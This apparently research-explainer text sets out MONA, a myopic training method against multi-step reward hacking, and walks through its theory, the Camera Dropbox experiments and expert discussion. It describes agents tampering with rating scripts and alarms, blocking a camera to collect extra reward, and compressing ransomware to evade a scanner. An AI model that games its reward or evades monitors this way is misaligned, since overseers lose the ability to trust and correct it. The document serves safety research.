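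Suppose the agent is equally likely to patch, write a test or edit the script. The true values of these actions are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.45, and editing the script adds 0.30 to the next rating. If the overseer rates the action the agent has just carried out, the edit earns 0.75, more than the test's 0.70. With decoupled approval, the extra 0.30 goes to whichever action she happens to be rating. The agent edits the script a third of the time, so every action's average rating rises by 0.10, to 0.60 for the patch, 0.80 for the test and 0.55 for the edit. The test still has the highest average rating, so the agent has no reason to tamper.

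This works because the tampering affects all ratings equally. If the edited script added 0.30 only to the ratings of further edits, an edit would earn 0.45 + 0.30p on average, where p is how often the agent edits the script. That exceeds the test's 0.70 once p is above about 0.83. An agent that edits the script less often than that would still learn to stop, but one that edits it more often would learn to do it always. Farquhar and colleagues say decoupled approval takes a similar approach to MONA but relies on stronger assumptions.

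Rating an action before the agent carries it out gives much the same protection more simply, since the action can't yet have changed the rating process. Neither arrangement helps against the patch that sounds durable, because the misleading description is part of the action the overseer rates.

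## Step size, optimization horizon and the cost in capability

MONA removes the incentive for hacks that take more than one step, so its protection depends on how much the agent can do in a single step. If the agent is allowed to finish the whole pipeline repair before anyone rates it, raising the alarm's threshold and installing a sloppy patch are parts of the same action. One reward then reinforces both, unless the overseer notices what the agent did.

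Very small steps also cause problems, because the overseer has to give far more ratings and has less to base each one on. If she rates every click and sees the agent open a configuration file, she can't tell whether it is about to read the alarm's settings or change them, so her rating is little better than a guess. For computer-using agents whose individual actions are as small as clicking a button, Shah suggested steps of perhaps 100 actions.

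### Steps an overseer can judge

Most tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a web server. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than what the agent would need to do unacceptable damage. Lindner similarly told Filan that the step should be the largest in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. Steps can be long for a weak agent but might need to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows how short.

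In the pipeline, a sensible step is one change whose purpose the agent can state, such as writing the test, correcting the code that reads dates or editing the alarm's settings. The company can check this choice by hiding a known bad change in steps of one, ten or a hundred edits and measuring how often the overseer finds it. It can also limit what a step can affect, for example by having the agent work on a copy of the pipeline, where even a long step can't delete the accountants' database.

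When steps are small and easy to undo, the agent can still succeed even if the overseer makes some mistakes. Shah's example is an agent that books a table at a restaurant. An inattentive overseer approves of clicking "Menu". At the next step she sees the menu, approves of going back, and then approves of clicking "Book". The agent is somewhat inefficient but still gets the table. Raising the alarm's threshold is also easy to undo, but only if the overseer notices it, and she has no reason to check an alarm that stays quiet.

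### Crediting several steps together

Developers can also give the agent more room by keeping the step as it is and lengthening the optimization horizon, M. In the M-step training that Farquhar and colleagues describe, each action gets credit for the immediate rewards of M steps, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything after that. Without discounting, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

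r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_I(s_(i+1), a_(i+1)) + … + r_I(s_(i+M−1), a_(i+M−1)) + r_A(s_(i+M−1), a_(i+M−1))

With M = 1, this is one-step training. (The indices printed in the paper differ slightly and don't reduce to its one-step formula.) With M = 3, writing the test gets credit for its own immediate reward, the rewards of the next two steps, and the overseer's estimate of what follows the third step. If M covers the whole task, the overseer has nothing left to estimate and the method is ordinary training.

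Discounting also makes an agent more short-sighted, but it reduces the weight of rewards gradually as they get further away. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for 35% of its value and one fifty steps later for 0.5%, so a large enough payoff from a distant hack can still reinforce the preparation for it. M-step training counts every reward inside the horizon in full and leaves out the rest.

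Rewards beyond the horizon can still influence an action indirectly. With M = 2, the first step gets credit for the second step's reward, and the second step for the third's. The third reward therefore changes what the agent learns to do at the second step, and the first step adapts to that. Farquhar and colleagues find these effects hard to predict but expect them to be more benign than those of optimizing for the later rewards directly. With M = 1 there is no such influence, because no action gets credit for what the agent does next.

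### Camera Dropbox

To test the effect of the horizon, Farquhar and colleagues built Camera Dropbox, a gridworld based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong. An agent pushes two boxes around a four-by-four grid with a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points at the hole. The attempt ends when a box drops in while the camera's view is clear, or after 50 steps. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step.

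The designers want exactly one box in the hole. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole without ending the attempt, and then push in the first. If the intended solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20, the agent's reward is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 for the intended solution and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 for the hack.

The researchers based the approval on an expert policy that pushes in one box as efficiently as possible. An action's approval was the reward this expert could expect from the resulting situation. Since the expert never goes for a second box, blocking the camera would only slow it down, so the agent gets no extra approval for blocking it. Anyone who had such an expert could copy it, so the researchers also added random noise to the approval to represent a less competent overseer.

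The agent had no neural network. It calculated the best action by value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the horizon, and the researchers varied M from 1 to 50. (As the paper describes the program, it seems to add approval at every step within the horizon, so the longer horizons may not match the formula exactly.)

With exact approval and M = 1, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first only from starting positions where the hack brought reward within a few steps, and eventually from all of them.

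When approval was noisy, an agent with a very short horizon often failed at the task. A longer horizon helped because the agent could rely more on the actual reward for a box and less on the noisy estimates. But if the horizon was too long, the agent found the hack. Lindner told Filan that, as he recalled, horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps avoided both problems. More noise raised the lower limit of this range but barely changed the upper limit, which depends on how many steps the hack takes. He had expected noise to do much more damage.

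When the noise in the approval had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost the reward for a whole box, the agent hacked more than it did without approval. However, without approval it needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

In another version, the agent needed one, two or three semi-transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be without the agent finding it. Outside a gridworld, a developer doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they have to guess a cautious horizon.

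Filan objected that people's mistakes aren't random noise. Lindner agreed that random noise is a mild test, because it rarely favours the steps that set up a hack. A systematic bias might favour them, though he thought this unlikely. He expected a somewhat longer horizon to make up for other biases, provided people change their minds when they see where a choice led.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks and PPO, using ten runs for each method. MONA agents learned to push in one box, while ordinary agents learned to block the camera. The researchers also applied MONA to an agent that already hacked every time, and it unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. This agent's result can't be explained by it never having come across the hack, which could happen with a new agent because one-step training also changes what an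 agent tries.

### A learned overseer in the same gridworld

The exact approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task. Heath replaced it with his learned overseer, made up of two simple classifiers. The table compares his best run with figures he calculated from Farquhar and colleagues' released results.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
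| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but they aren't an independent replication, because Heath didn't rerun the training at full length. The third row comes from a pilot in which the agent trained for 1,536 steps, enough for only about 30 full-length attempts, compared with about a million steps in the original. Most configurations ran with a single random seed.

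An agent that has barely learned to push boxes can't carry out a hack that takes two of them. As Heath points out, the absence of hacking may therefore be due to weak training, or to classifiers too poor for the agent to learn from. Stopping ordinary training after the same 1,536 steps would help decide between these explanations. If the ordinarily trained agent doesn't hack either, the 0% in the third row is no evidence that the learned overseer is safe. The 11.9% is equally weak evidence of how much MONA reduces capability, because longer training might raise it a great deal.

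### Why a less accurate overseer needs a longer horizon

Earlier theory predicts the lower limit found in Camera Dropbox. In 2018, Wen Sun and others showed that an agent with exact estimates of future reward needs to look only one step ahead, but needs a longer horizon as the estimates get worse. In 2021, Ching-An Cheng and others analysed a similar combination of a short horizon and outside guidance, though their aim was to help agents explore and learn faster, not to prevent reward hacking.

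A simple version of the argument starts from the bound of 2eT for a task of T steps, where e is the largest error in the overseer's estimates. Suppose the agent works in blocks of M steps. In each block it collects the real rewards, and the overseer estimates only the value of the situation at the end. One wrong estimate can cost the agent at most 2e, as before, but there are now only T/M blocks, so the total loss is at most

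2eT/M

For a 200-step repair with errors of up to 0.05, the bound falls from 20 when M = 1 to 1 when M = 20 and 0.40 when M = 50.

This argument assumes the rewards within each block are correct. If the agent raises the alarm's threshold early in a block and the quiet alarm earns a reward later in the same block, training reinforces the tampering. So lengthening the horizon makes the agent depend less on the overseer's forecasts and more on the measurements, and a company has to decide which it trusts more.

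A longer horizon doesn't always raise the return. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent chooses between two paths and then has no further choices. The individual rewards that Lindner recalled from memory to Filan add up to the totals in the paper.

| | Upper path | Lower path |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards at the three steps | 1, −10, 100 | −1, 10, −100 |
| Total after one step | 1 | −1 |
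| Total after two steps | −9 | 9 |
| Total after three steps | 91 | −91 |

Without approval, an agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends with −91. The one-step agent does better only by luck. With exact approval it wouldn't need luck, because the overseer would add 90 to the upper path's first reward and subtract 90 from the lower path's.

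The same kind of accident can lead an agent into a hack that takes longer than its horizon, if the preparation happens to earn a reward of its own. Lindner and his colleagues found no assumptions they were happy with that would rule this out. Filan suggested assuming that each reward tends to be close to the one before it, which would make such reversals rare. But a developer can't rely on that assumption without knowing the task. They would do better to try several horizons and test each agent on results that weren't part of its reward.

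### Move 37

An agent trained on approval will not learn a good action that the overseer fails to recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Ordinary training could discover such moves because it rewarded winning, which is defined by the rules of Go. An overseer who judged the move before seeing the rest of the game would probably have rated it low.

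Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is a good example. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move, and when he came back he thought about it for a long time rather than dismissing it. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand it fairly soon. A top professional might therefore have rated it well, though a strong amateur probably wouldn't have.

He thinks some of the opening moves that AI programs introduced are better examples. A human player sees an obvious reply that seems to refute the move, then finds that the program has an answer. After this happens two or three times, the opening move makes sense. Looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to understand it, in a game that typically lasts 200 moves. If so, a modest horizon would recover much of what one-step training loses.

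Filan proposed testing this by training a Go program on position ratings from a player at the level of a good amateur, to see how far the program could surpass that player. Go would be a clean test of the loss in capability, because the agent can't tamper with the final result. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately used a faulty measured reward in their language-model experiments, so the results don't show how much capability MONA would lose when the reward is correct.

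Lindner expects the loss in capability to be tolerable because judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. When he advises students, he often recognises excellent research proposals that he would never have thought of himself. An agent trained on his ratings could therefore become better at research than he is, and one trained on the ratings of stronger researchers could become better still. He doesn't claim that such an agent would match one trained on outcomes with a well-specified reward.

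How far the agent can improve on the overseer depends on how well the ratings track quality. Suppose an agent writes 100 proposals, and their quality and the overseer's ratings both follow a bell curve. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, the top-rated proposal is on average 2 standard deviations better than a typical one. If it is 0.2, the gain is only 0.5. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study were closer to the second case, since their scores for ideas correlated only weakly with the scores of the finished projects on most measures. Lindner's argument therefore supports some improvement on the overseer, but an overseer who recognises a clever proposal doesn't necessarily know whether it will succeed.

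### Who has to do the predicting

Ngo's main practical objection to one-step training was that it moves the burden of prediction from the agent to the overseer. In ordinary training, the overseer only has to recognise a good outcome, and the agent finds out which actions lead to it. With one-step training, she has to foresee every mechanism she wants the agent to use, so she needs to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. AlphaGo's designers could write a short program to check who had won. Ngo thought that needing to understand the merits of each move first would have delayed the project by years or decades.

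He gave the example of an agent that sends an email. In ordinary training, an overseer who can't tell whether the email is good can give it a reward of 0, then reward the agent after seeing the reply. In one-step training, she has to choose the reward when the agent sends the email.

Shah answered that someone has to predict the long-term effects, because nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback on a single action. If the agent makes the predictions, people have to trust it to choose what they would consider good, and they don't know how to ensure that. The overseer therefore has to make them, perhaps with the agent's help. Shah had in mind an overseer made up of a person and AI systems working together, for example through debate. Together they would be more capable than the agent in training, so the agent could become more capable than any human and still be less capable than its overseer.

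Ngo agreed that plans lasting years or decades require forecasts under either method. But he expected most consequences that matter to appear within minutes, and most training to take place in simulations, where running a task to its end takes few resources. For an agent already deployed, developers could wait a week or a month to see the consequences.

Shah also suggested that the overseer could watch the whole attempt and then rate each action separately. Ngo pointed out that this removes the protection against manipulation, because an overseer who has been misled about the final result will approve of every action that helped to mislead her. He called this arrangement semi-myopia and thought it worth exploring, since it makes the overseer's task easier, although it also leads to more manipulation.

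Ngo is right about tasks with quick results that the agent can't corrupt, because the overseer's forecasts then add work and error while protecting against very little. For effects that take decades, Shah is right. The pipeline repair lies between these cases. The company could wait a month for the result, so the risk of tampering is a stronger reason to use forecasts there than the delay is.

The forecasts also cost money. Filan asked whether one-step training might save computing power, because it doesn't have to pass later rewards back to earlier steps. Lindner thought producing the approval would probably cost more than this saves. But he had seen MONA agents explore more efficiently in some experiments, because they quickly learned good first steps and then continued from there.

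### When to use it

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA. They thought agents were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify a loss in performance, and they recommended better monitoring first. They expected MONA to become necessary when developers can no longer assume they will detect and fix reward hacking in time, for instance if models can copy themselves to other machines.

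They made an exception for cases in which a developer can't tolerate even a few disguised safety failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all. Their example is an agent trained to make money with a computer. It discovers that it can email people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay, but a program that scans outgoing code detects the ransomware. If ordinary training then penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alert, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer than leaving it uncompressed.

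That argument depends on the step size. If the agent compresses the code in one step and sends it in the next, the reward for avoiding the scanner doesn't reinforce the compression. If it does both in one step and the scanner's alert lowers that step's reward, one-step training also favours compressing the code.

When someone asked Shah why companies weren't already training computer-using agents this way if it worked, he declined to speculate because he works for one of them. He did say that MONA usually lowers the measured reward and that there wasn't yet much serious reward hacking for it to prevent.

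The advice against using MONA holds only while agents are weak and little is at stake. If an agent in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems to find out how the evaluation's scorer works, its developer could no longer call it too weak to matter.

Whether MONA would have prevented such a break-in depends on how the agent came to attempt it. If the agent had learned over many steps that studying the scorer leads to more reward later, one-step training would have removed that incentive. If it had learned this from single steps, or had picked up goals of its own, one-step training might have made no difference. MONA therefore seems most worth trying on agents that work for a long time with access to networks and to the systems that score them, while ordinary training suits short tasks whose results the agent can't access.
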